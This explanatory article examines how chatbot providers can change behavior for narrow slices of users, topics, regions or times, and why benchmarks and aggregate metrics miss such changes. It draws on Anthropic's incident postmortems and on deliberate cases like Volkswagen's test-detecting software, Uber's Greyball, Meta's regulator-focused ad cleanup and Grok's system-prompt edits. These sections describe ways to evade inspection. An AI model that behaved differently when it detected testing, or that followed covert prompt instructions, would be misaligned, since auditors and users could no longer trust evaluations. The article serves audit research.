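# Narrowly targeted behavior changes that escape aggregate evaluation of AI models

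## What a narrowly targeted change is and where it can be made

A company that runs an AI chatbot can change its answers for one country, one subject or one week and leave everything else as it was. The companies behind China's large chatbots do this openly each June during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Ding's *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped answering questions about photographed test papers during exam hours from June 7 to 10, 2025. The restriction returned in 2026, when Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) described a block that applied only while students were sitting an exam and did not affect everyday questions. Someone asking for a recipe during exam hours would have noticed no change, and a standard set of text questions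 would have produced the usual score.

The exam block is a *narrowly targeted change*, meaning a change in a deployed model's behavior that applies only when the user, account, topic, region or time meets some condition. The requests or users that meet the condition are the *slice*. Here the slice is photographs of exam questions sent to Chinese services during a few hours on each of four days. An *aggregate evaluation* is a test or statistic that reports one average over many requests or users. Behavior inside a slice can change completely with little or no change in that average, because the slice is small or because the test doesn't sample it.

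Providers usually make these changes with a *conditional rule*, an instruction in software or in a prompt that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. They can put such a rule in many places in a chat service.

### The path of one request

A chatbot user sees a text box and an answer. A developer can often reach what is nominally the same model through an API, which lets programs send requests directly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided both routes into nine layers, from input handling to output display, and could hold only some of them constant from outside. The steps below follow a chat request in a typical order, though products differ.

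The service first looks up the user's identity, subscription plan and apparent location. It then checks its *feature flags*, which are server-side switches that turn a setting on for chosen accounts or a chosen share of traffic. OpenAI manages its flags with a system called Statsig, and its job advertisement for a *Product Manager, Statsig* lists ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and model measurement among the teams that rely on it. According to Statsig's *Feature Gate rule criteria*, a rule can test user ID, email address, country, IP address, app version, browser, operating system, device model, membership of a saved segment such as paying customers, the current time, and any custom field the developer supplies. Statsig checks the rules in order and stops at the first that fits the user. Each rule has a percentage that sets the share of matching users who get the feature. In Statsig's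 example, the feature goes to all company staff, 20 percent of users with an English locale and 10 percent of everyone else.

The assignment is stable, so a user in the 20 percent stays there until someone reshuffles the pool or changes the rule. An auditor who repeats a request from one account will therefore keep seeing the same side of the split. Statsig's customers can also mark an attribute as private, so the software uses it to evaluate the rule but keeps it out of the logs. All of this takes little work, and OpenAI offers a plugin that lets a team edit targeting rules by asking Codex in plain language.

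Restricting a setting to one country for one week takes a country condition, a start time and an end time. Restricting it to one topic is harder at this step, because a flag tests facts about the user and can test a message's topic only if another program passes it in. The topic test normally has to happen at a later step.

A narrowly targeted change could be made in the *router*, the software that decides which model or server answers a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and explicit requests, such as to think hard. Users who had reached a usage limit got a smaller model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing routing by topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that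 the system may switch models mid-chat, one message at a time, when a conversation touches on sensitive and emotional topics. Routing can also depend on an account's standing. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback to a less capable model for suspected hacking. A router can change which model answers a user without altering any model's weights, the numbers set by training.

Next the server assembles the *system prompt*, text the provider places before the user's message to instruct the model. The server can insert a paragraph for one country or one plan, and that paragraph can include its own condition in plain language, such as an instruction to decline questions about the exam. A flag for the region and dates plus a sentence for the topic is enough to build the kind of rule described at the start. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of generic system prompts by adding publicly circulated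 versions to API requests. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the 94.8 percent they found in the chat interfaces, while the accuracy gap between the API and the chat interfaces hardly changed. Those prompts may have been out of date and were not written to change behavior on a single topic, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a targeted paragraph could do.

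User data enters at about the same point. A *memory store* is saved information about one user that the service feeds to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT's saved memories sit inside the system prompt with a timestamp, according to *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, from the security blog Embrace The Red. Details from past chats may also be added to new ones, much like custom instructions (standing preferences that a user types into the settings). These details change over time, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*. The newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* rewrites the store in the background from the user's chat history. In one example from OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for take-out food that is still available tonight. ChatGPT listed restaurants near Portola Valley, California, when its memory was up to date, but a stale memory led it to list all-night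 places in Singapore, where the user had once been traveling.

The model may also receive retrieved documents, such as search results, uploaded files and records from connected services. Which documents it receives depends on the question, what the user has connected and where the feature is available. For instance, ChatGPT's Finances feature bases answers on a user's financial accounts and is open to users in the United States, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A provider can alter a search index, a ranking or a list of blocked sites without changing the model. Web pages also change, which can shift answers on one topic even when the provider has done nothing.

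A provider can also change the model weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were building a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, fluent in the local dialect and possibly with content restrictions. Weights have no access to account data, so a change in them can depend on a user's country or plan only if the model's input reveals these details, or if the provider trains a separate copy and routes chosen users to it. A change in the weights carries over to the API if the API serves the same copy of the model, so a benchmark with the right questions could detect it there. Wang and colleagues could not confirm from outside that the API served the same copy.

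The output filter comes last. It is a program that checks an answer and may block or replace it. Similar programs check what the user sends. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. In 2025, Doubao replied that a picture of a test paper was "not in compliance with rules". The refusal seems to have come from an input filter, but this is a guess, since a sentence in the system prompt could have produced the same reply.

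The steps differ in what they can test and in whether a change there touches the weights:

| Step | User or tier | Topic | Region | Time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account lookup and feature flags | Yes | Only if another program supplies it | Yes | Yes | Untouched |
| Router | Yes | Yes | If it receives account data | Yes | Untouched, but another model may answer |
| System prompt | Yes, by inserting different text | Yes, in words | Yes, by inserting different text | Yes, by inserting different text | Untouched |
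| Memory store and custom instructions | One user at a time | Yes, by relevance | Through stored facts such as a home town | Through updates to stored facts | Untouched |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, through connected accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untouched |
| Model weights | Through the text, or a separate copy | Yes | Through the text, or a separate copy | Through the text, or a separate copy | Changed |
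| Output filter | If it receives account data | Yes | If it receives account data | Yes | Untouched |

### The ordinary checks

Providers and outside testers already monitor AI models closely. Each of their usual methods averages over a particular population, and that population determines which changes the method can detect.

Benchmark suites are fixed lists of questions with known answers, which testers normally run through the API. The average score is taken over those questions, not over users. A plain API request also carries no memory store, consumer system prompt or consumer flags, so the test leaves out most of the steps above. Wang and colleagues put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the API and the chat product, and found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. This difference reflects the whole chat product,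 and they could not attribute it to any one layer.

In an A/B test, the provider randomly splits all eligible users into two groups, gives one group a new version, and compares the groups' averages. This suits a change that the experimenters are deliberately testing. But a standing rule for a small set of users applies to them in both groups, so its effect cancels out of the comparison.

A *staged rollout* means releasing a change to a small share of traffic first and watching for problems. Statsig recommends steps of 2, 10, 50 and 100 percent, and produces new metrics at each step. The early metrics are averages over a random sample of qualifying users, which contains fewer users of any rare kind than the full traffic does.

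Usage dashboards count things like messages sent, refusals, errors and returning users. They cover all traffic in a period, and because they mostly count events, heavy users affect the figures more. Staff can break the figures down by attributes such as country or plan, but only if those attributes were logged.

User feedback comes from people who press a button or write a complaint. Companies also use it to shape their products. OpenAI, for example, trained the GPT-5 router partly on how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. User feedback is weak for detecting narrowly targeted changes because each user sees only their own answers. A person whose chatbot has become vaguer on one subject has no obvious way to learn that another user's has not.

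An outside auditor can make that comparison. A *paired test* sends the same request twice with one thing changed and compares the answers. Wang and colleagues changed the route, and ran the chat side from 11 *test accounts*, which an auditor creates to imitate a kind of user. All accounts with a given provider had the same subscription tier, so the study could not show what a user on another tier would get. A *volunteer panel* is closer to real conditions because real users let researchers send test requests through their accounts or collect their answers. A *check query* is an audit question whose true production answer the auditor already knows from another source, which helps the auditor notice special treatment. All these tests have limited *power*, the probability of detecting a change of a given size when it exists, and the number of requests needed grows quickly as slices get smaller.

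### Accidental, hidden, and without a rule

A change can be deliberate or accidental, and a single change can have both intended and unintended effects. When companies in China restricted AI tools during the national gaokao exams, they meant to stop candidates from cheating. The restrictions also inadvertently affected some university students, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). Investigators therefore have to judge intent separately for each effect. Comparing answers will not reveal it, so they need records or testimony from the people who made the change.

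A provider can also disclose a change or hide it. *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑* ("AI photo answering disabled during the gaokao") describes a test by two journalists, 伍 and 霍 (2026), outside an exam site in Shenzhen on June 7, 2026. They sent Doubao the same screenshot of a mock paper from two phones. The iPhone showed a notice that the function was off during the exam to keep it fair and would return after each session. The Huawei phone showed only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. One attempt per phone is too few to explain the difference, which might be due to an older version of the app. Still, a user who saw only the second message would have had no reason to suspect an exam rule.

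Some changes are only partly disclosed. Turley promised, in a statement on emotional conversations, that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But the technology site The Decoder reported that users got no notice when the model switched, so the disclosure reaches only people who already know to ask. OpenAI has since set a stricter standard for some cases. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on intended model behavior, commits the company to further transparency when system messages or local laws change behavior significantly. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) goes further and commits OpenAI to indicating in each response what type of information is missing for legal reasons, and why. Auditors would need to test whether the product does this.

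The last distinction is between a rule that the provider wrote and a difference that the model produces by itself from user data. The exam block is a written rule, and there is presumably a setting for it in the companies' systems that a person could find and read. The two lists of restaurants differed because the model was given different facts, and no one at OpenAI wrote an instruction to make them differ. The same mechanism could make answers on medicine or politics vary with what a user has revealed about themselves. Finding that variation would require comparing the answers, because the provider's configuration would contain no conditional rule for it.

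### Most targeting has an ordinary explanation

Much targeting is legitimate. Users ask for some of it, such as when a vegetarian wants ChatGPT to remember their diet. Schools and governments ask for some as well. OpenAI, for example, is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum. The exam block has a public rationale. In *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, Shan (2026) reports the internet law scholar Xie Yongjiang's view that AI could magnify the smallest loophole in exam security. Providers also restrict some capabilities to people they have vetted through trusted-access programs. Academic laboratories on one ChatGPT plan, for example, need such approval before they can use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences.

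None of the three distinctions settles whether a case is acceptable. A provider may have good reason to hide the exact threshold of an abuse filter, and a disclosed restriction can still be objectionable. For example, one person who worked on the Emirati project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. An auditor can test a model against this rule, but must use judgment to decide when a change of emphasis has become a change of substance.

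The practical problem is that accounts often differ for legitimate reasons. Between September 29 and October 9, 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed always-on agents for eligible Pro users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, a beta feature for personal Pro accounts whose owners were 18 or older, and a new GPT-6 release that gave paying subscribers one model and users of the Free and Go plans another. Even accounts on the same plan could differ. When GPT-6.1 Terra arrived on October 26, some Plus and Pro users got it in the default settings for ChatGPT's Work mode, while others had GPT-6.1 Sol. Two subscribers who compared answers that week could have found a real difference between their accounts that the release notes would have explained.

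## Incident reports: accidental changes that hit only part of the traffic

Release notes list only the changes a company knows about. In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot and family of models, started getting worse answers because Anthropic had unknowingly introduced faults. The company published a postmortem (an engineering report on a failure) that September and another in April 2026, after a second round of complaints. These two reports are the best public record of changes that affected only part of a provider's traffic and that its own checks missed.

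These faults only loosely fit the definition of a narrowly targeted change. Nobody chose who got the worse answers. That usually depended on a technical condition, such as which server handled a request or how long a session had been idle. But testers faced much the same difficulty as with targeted changes, because most requests were fine.

### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and offers it both directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error that began on August 5 sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Users got worse answers from those servers.

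At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16 percent. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share was much lower on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent of requests on Vertex AI.

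A fault that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. If each request had independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30 percent chance of hitting the fault at least once. In practice the routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. The bad answers were therefore concentrated in some users' conversations, and those users had a persistently worse model while others saw nothing wrong. This clustering also makes a sample of requests less informative than its size suggests.

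On August 25 Anthropic deployed a bad setting to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The company seems to have caught this quickly on some models and not on others. Willison (2025) quoted an early notice in which Anthropic said it had reversed a server update after about 56 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. The dates in the notice match those of the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 until September 2.

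A third fault, which was harder to diagnose, came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. When Claude writes, the server calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic found these with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token. Engineers had seen a related symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround, which happened to hide this bug as well. They removed the workaround in late August, believing they had fixed the cause.

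Tokens then went missing only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

### Why the company's checks missed them

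Anthropic was running benchmarks and safety evaluations and tracking performance metrics at the time. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month.

Anthropic blamed its evaluations first. They were noisy, and they could miss errors because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gives a correct final answer. Even a better test would have had trouble detecting the problem, because it affected so few requests. Suppose that misrouted requests scored ten points lower. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the average score would have fallen by 0.08 points. In the worst hour, with 16 percent affected, it would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

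The complaints were also confusing because each fault had different symptoms and appeared at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change, though a good record of changes might have suggested the link. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Most users would want to keep this protection, but it made the faults harder to investigate.

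The postmortem gives less detail on why the canary groups revealed nothing. The routing error was plausibly missed because it was small when it began. A different change made it grow 24 days later, and by then anyone watching the original release for trouble would probably have stopped.

The public learned the extent of the problem in stages. On September 9, in a series of status notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two bugs and said "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It gave the figures of 16 and 30 percent in the full postmortem, which was out by September 17.

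### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next set of faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so a benchmark run through the API would have missed all of them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made between March 4 and April 16.

One of the changes was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box, but most users stayed on the default, and many felt that the tool had become worse. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7 and called the change "the wrong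 tradeoff".

A change meant to save money and time introduced the stale-session bug on March 26. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation to the model at each turn, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To avoid reprocessing this text, the servers keep a temporary copy, called a cache, which they delete after a period of inactivity. A user who comes back later has to pay for the entire history to be processed again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a member of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which a single message after an hour's break could use up much of a subscriber's allowance.

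Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, and then go back to sending the full history. But the instruction to delete stayed on, so at every later turn the program told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also meant that the cached copy no longer matched the history being sent, which probably explains why other users complained that their allowances were running out early.

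The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. To catch it, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers and changed how messages queued. The other changed how reasoning appeared on screen and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

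The last change was a single system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it on April 16 along with a new model, Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

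Anthropic did not say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary. With enough tests, one will show a small drop by chance, though a drop on two models is less likely to be chance. The length limit was probably harmful, but the 3 percent figure is a rough estimate for one kind of task.

The three changes overlapped only in part, which helps explain why people comparing their experiences online contradicted one another. In mid-March, a user with the default settings was affected only by the lower effort. By the end of the month, the same user could also have lost Claude's reasoning after a long break. For several days in mid-April, none of the three changes would have affected someone with up-to-date software.

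### One developer's session logs

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as the writer of a long post on Claude Code's GitHub page. LeadDev quoted her as writing that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". She cited an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

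The press credited the analysis to Laurenzo, but the logs seem to belong to benvanik (2026), who posted the same counts in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and said Claude had produced that document from his own data. The logs run from January 30 to April 1, 2026. In the first two weeks, Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited, but between March 8 and 23 it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. The user interrupted Claude 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls, up from 0.9.

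These measurements are useful because they track the tool's behavior in one person's work over time. They also raise a problem for Anthropic's account, since reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest change in the postmortem.

The document attributed the problem to a new setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this setting affected only the display. He pointed to two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning: a switch on February 9 to "adaptive thinking", where the model decides how long to think, and the lower effort default in March. The February switch fits the timing much better. Anthropic left it out of the postmortem, presumably because it considered the switch an improvement. In a later thread with Cherny, one user who tried turning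 adaptive thinking off reported a huge difference, while another said the answers were just as poor.

Parts of the analysis are weak. A script to catch Claude trying to stop work early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the developer wrote it in response to the decline, so the lack of earlier detections means little. He also ran one to three sessions at once in February but ten or more in March, on more projects, which could have changed how much reading each edit required. The table of costs shows an 80-fold rise in API requests from February to March, but it lists 5,608 user prompts and only 1,498 requests for February. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so some of February's records are probably missing.

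benvanik also checked a popular theory that Claude got worse during American working hours. After March 8 its estimated reasoning was actually shorter outside those hours. The document still argued that Anthropic was rationing computing power by load, partly because the hourly figures varied so widely, but the highest of them rested on 13 samples.

### Complaints as the alarm

Users raised the alarm in both incidents, and engineers then worked back to the causes:

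| Fault | Time to a fix | Part of the traffic | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 30 days | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Investigation after complaints |
| Corrupted output | About 3 days on Opus 4 and 4.1, 8 on Sonnet 4 | Some requests on TPU servers | Anthropic traced it to a server update |
| Dropped tokens | 9 days on Haiku 3.5, 17 on Opus 3 | Certain batch sizes and configurations | Anthropic saw it on Haiku 3.5; user reports pointed to Opus 3 |
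| Lower effort default | 34 days | Users who had not chosen a setting | User feedback |
| Stale-session bug | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an hour | User reports |
| Length limit | 4 days | Claude Code sessions with the new prompt | Broader tests during the investigation |

The length limit was the quickest of the 2026 changes to go, perhaps because Anthropic was already looking for trouble when it went out.

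User complaints are most useful when an engineer can check them. Anthropic thanked the people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when users said Codex was getting worse, neither the OpenAI team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team changed its feedback command so that staff could trace a report to the exact hardware that had served the conversation, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Engineers also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and removed them. One bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

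Outside measurements were less decisive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52 percent of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. The firms measured different things, and neither figure isolates the effect of any of the three changes.

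A daily public benchmark of Claude Code had a similar problem. In a discussion of its results, Thariq, from the Claude Code team, confirmed a fault that had lasted from January 26 to 28, 2026. But a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, objected that the benchmark ran only 50 tasks once a day, and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times. If Claude solves about half of 50 tasks, a single day's score has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, which is too wide to detect a 3 percent drop.

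Companies can also be slow to believe their users. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then defended some of the changes as benefiting users. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". However, people complain about every popular chatbot, and some complaints reflect bad luck or harder tasks. The OpenAI team looked hard for one large fault behind the complaints about Codex and did not find one.

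### What the promised fixes would catch

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its production systems. Continuous tests would probably have caught the routing error at its peak. When the error affected only 0.8 percent of requests, the tests would have needed very many requests or a separate score for each group of servers, because sticky routing could keep a whole test session on healthy machines. They would have missed the stale-session bug unless a test included a long break. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters, which should catch stray Thai but not a fluent wrong answer.

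Anthropic's 2025 promises mostly concerned the servers, but the faults in spring 2026 were in the product built around the model. The company now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. This testing would probably have stopped the length limit, since that is how the company found the problem. An instruction that affected only one subject could still pass if the evaluations had no questions about that subject.

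Anthropic also promised slower, more gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence. That policy would cover the effort default but might not cover the stale-session bug, because the engineers thought they were making a harmless efficiency improvement. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the stale-session bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew which changes had caused the problems, and it did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

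Anthropic also promised that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This removes the differences caused by internal experiments, but the display change had hidden the stale-session bug in the public version too. In October 2025, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same Codex setup as its customers, but its investigation still missed a fault that was already a month old. Fitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex was deleting settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Most people noticed nothing, but some tools ran 11 to 300 times slower on certain scientific and GPU setups.

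Fitch, an outside engineer, reported the cause in January 2026. OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the first affected release. His account is partly aimed at recruiters, but OpenAI's release notes credit his investigation. Employees can only test a product on the machines they have and in the ways they use it.

### Faults that nobody would report

All these cases became public because enough people noticed something wrong. The misrouted requests on Vertex AI, fewer than four in a million, would almost certainly never have led to an investigation by themselves. Anthropic could count them only because it had already found the cause elsewhere. Nobody knows how many faults of that size go undiscovered, so we cannot use these incidents to estimate how often faults affect small slices of traffic.

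Most of the users who complained were in a good position to notice a change. Programmers use the same tool all day, remember how it behaved last week, and find out when their code fails. People who run Claude in automated pipelines have a harder time noticing. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a drop in quality there can stay hidden for several tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a medicine or an election has no earlier answer to compare the new one with.

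The figures for the Claude incidents come almost entirely from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, but Nolan found widespread speculation that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for the 2026 decline. The published evidence does not settle this. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, although it had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent results when it lowered the default effort. That claim is consistent with the decision only if "model" excludes the product's settings, a distinction few customers would draw.

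A deliberate change could be much harder to find than any of these faults. It could affect a few hundred people on one subject and give them fluent, reasonable answers they had no cause to question. If one of them complained, the staff who handled the report might see nothing wrong with the answer, and anyone who knew about the change might have good reason not to publish a postmortem.

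## Deliberate rules for chosen people, topics or inspectors

Companies have also deliberately written targeted rules. The best-documented cases are outside AI, because prosecutors, regulators and reporters obtained internal documents about a carmaker, a ride-hailing company and a social network. The known chatbot cases are more recent, and users exposed most of them using little more than screenshots and log files.

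### Rules for inspectors

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that fully activated the emissions controls only during an official test. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the software in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. It recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These few signals were enough to identify the test because it is a published sequence of speeds, driven on rollers with the wheels pointing straight ahead. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

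Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring the cars again outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected American diesels to do well, had paid them to drive three cars with portable test equipment. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, passed in the laboratory but emitted 5 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road.

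The researchers published these results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that December. It admitted using the rule in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale, while regulators were refusing to certify its 2016 diesels. An outside tester with no power to block sales might have waited much longer for an explanation.

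The rule also misfired. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, parts of the exhaust system began failing in customers' cars around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the hardware. They changed the software to start cars in road mode and added the steering-wheel check so that it recognized tests more accurately. A rule that must infer when a test is under way will sometimes be wrong, and its errors can leave evidence that auditors weren't looking for.

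Uber's Greyball software targeted people instead of tests. It showed suspected officials a fake version of the app, with "ghost cars" that would never arrive. According to Fortune (2017), Uber identified officials by watching how people used the app, tracing their credit cards to police financial institutions and drawing digital boundaries around municipal offices. The original New York Times report, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, said that Uber's legal team had approved the tool. Greyball was part of a program to root out people who Uber thought were using or targeting its service improperly, so the tool could presumably serve legitimate purposes too.

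The best figures on Greyball come from an investigation by the city of Portland, Oregon. Uber began operating there without permits in December 2014 and used Greyball until the city approved its service in April 2015, according to a later Fortune article (2017). Gizmodo reports that the city counted 17 blocked rider accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and 29 denied ride requests. Nobody would have noticed 29 failed requests over several months in a count of all the city's rides.

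A video from late 2014 captured Greyball in use as Erich England, a Portland code enforcement inspector, tried to get a ride. But someone who can't get a car can't tell that the app is treating them differently. The explanation came in March 2017, when the program was up to three years old and four current and former Uber employees described it to the Times and provided documents. Within days Uber promised to stop using Greyball against regulators, and Portland imposed no fine.

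Anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram in Meta's public Ad Library. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Interaksyon, reports that Japanese regulators were using the library to look for scam ads, and that Meta feared Japan would force it to verify advertisers' identities. Meta staff therefore worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In Carrier Management's version of the story (2025), an internal document describes the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads.

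Users also benefited, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the archive. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the removals were part of genuine enforcement. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at the company, called the strategy "regulatory theatre", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both descriptions could be partly true, because the deleted ads were real scams, but Meta's choice of which ones to delete made the regulators' sample cleaner than the rest of its ads. Japan did not impose verification, and Meta later developed a "global playbook" based on the approach.

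Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had already revealed that Meta internally projected it would earn about $16 billion in a year, or 10 percent of its revenue, from ads for scams and banned goods.

A paired test comparing an inspector's account with an ordinary one would have missed this, because the ads were gone for everyone and both accounts would have received the same clean results. An auditor would have needed search terms that Meta had not anticipated. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) use the episode to motivate their theory of audits in which the company cannot see which queries count. They write that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords. The Reuters account supports a slightly weaker claim, that Meta worked from the most popular searches in Japan and believed these were what regulators saw.

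### Rules for topics and names

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 3 had come out days earlier and could display its reasoning. That reasoning referred to an instruction in the system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction was real. He said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it after users pointed it out.

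A second edit was far more conspicuous. On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's earnings. xAI said the next day that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to add stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and to publish Grok's system prompts.

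xAI did not name the person, and nobody outside the company has been able to check its account of the May edit. Many people suspected Musk, who had often made similar claims about South Africa, but no published evidence identifies who did it. Even if the company's explanation is accurate, one person was able to change what Grok told the public on a political subject, three months after another employee had done much the same thing.

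People noticed the May edit within hours, largely because it affected Grok's answers on other topics. Grok also replied in public, so anyone could compare its answers to different users. An instruction that took effect only in private chats about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

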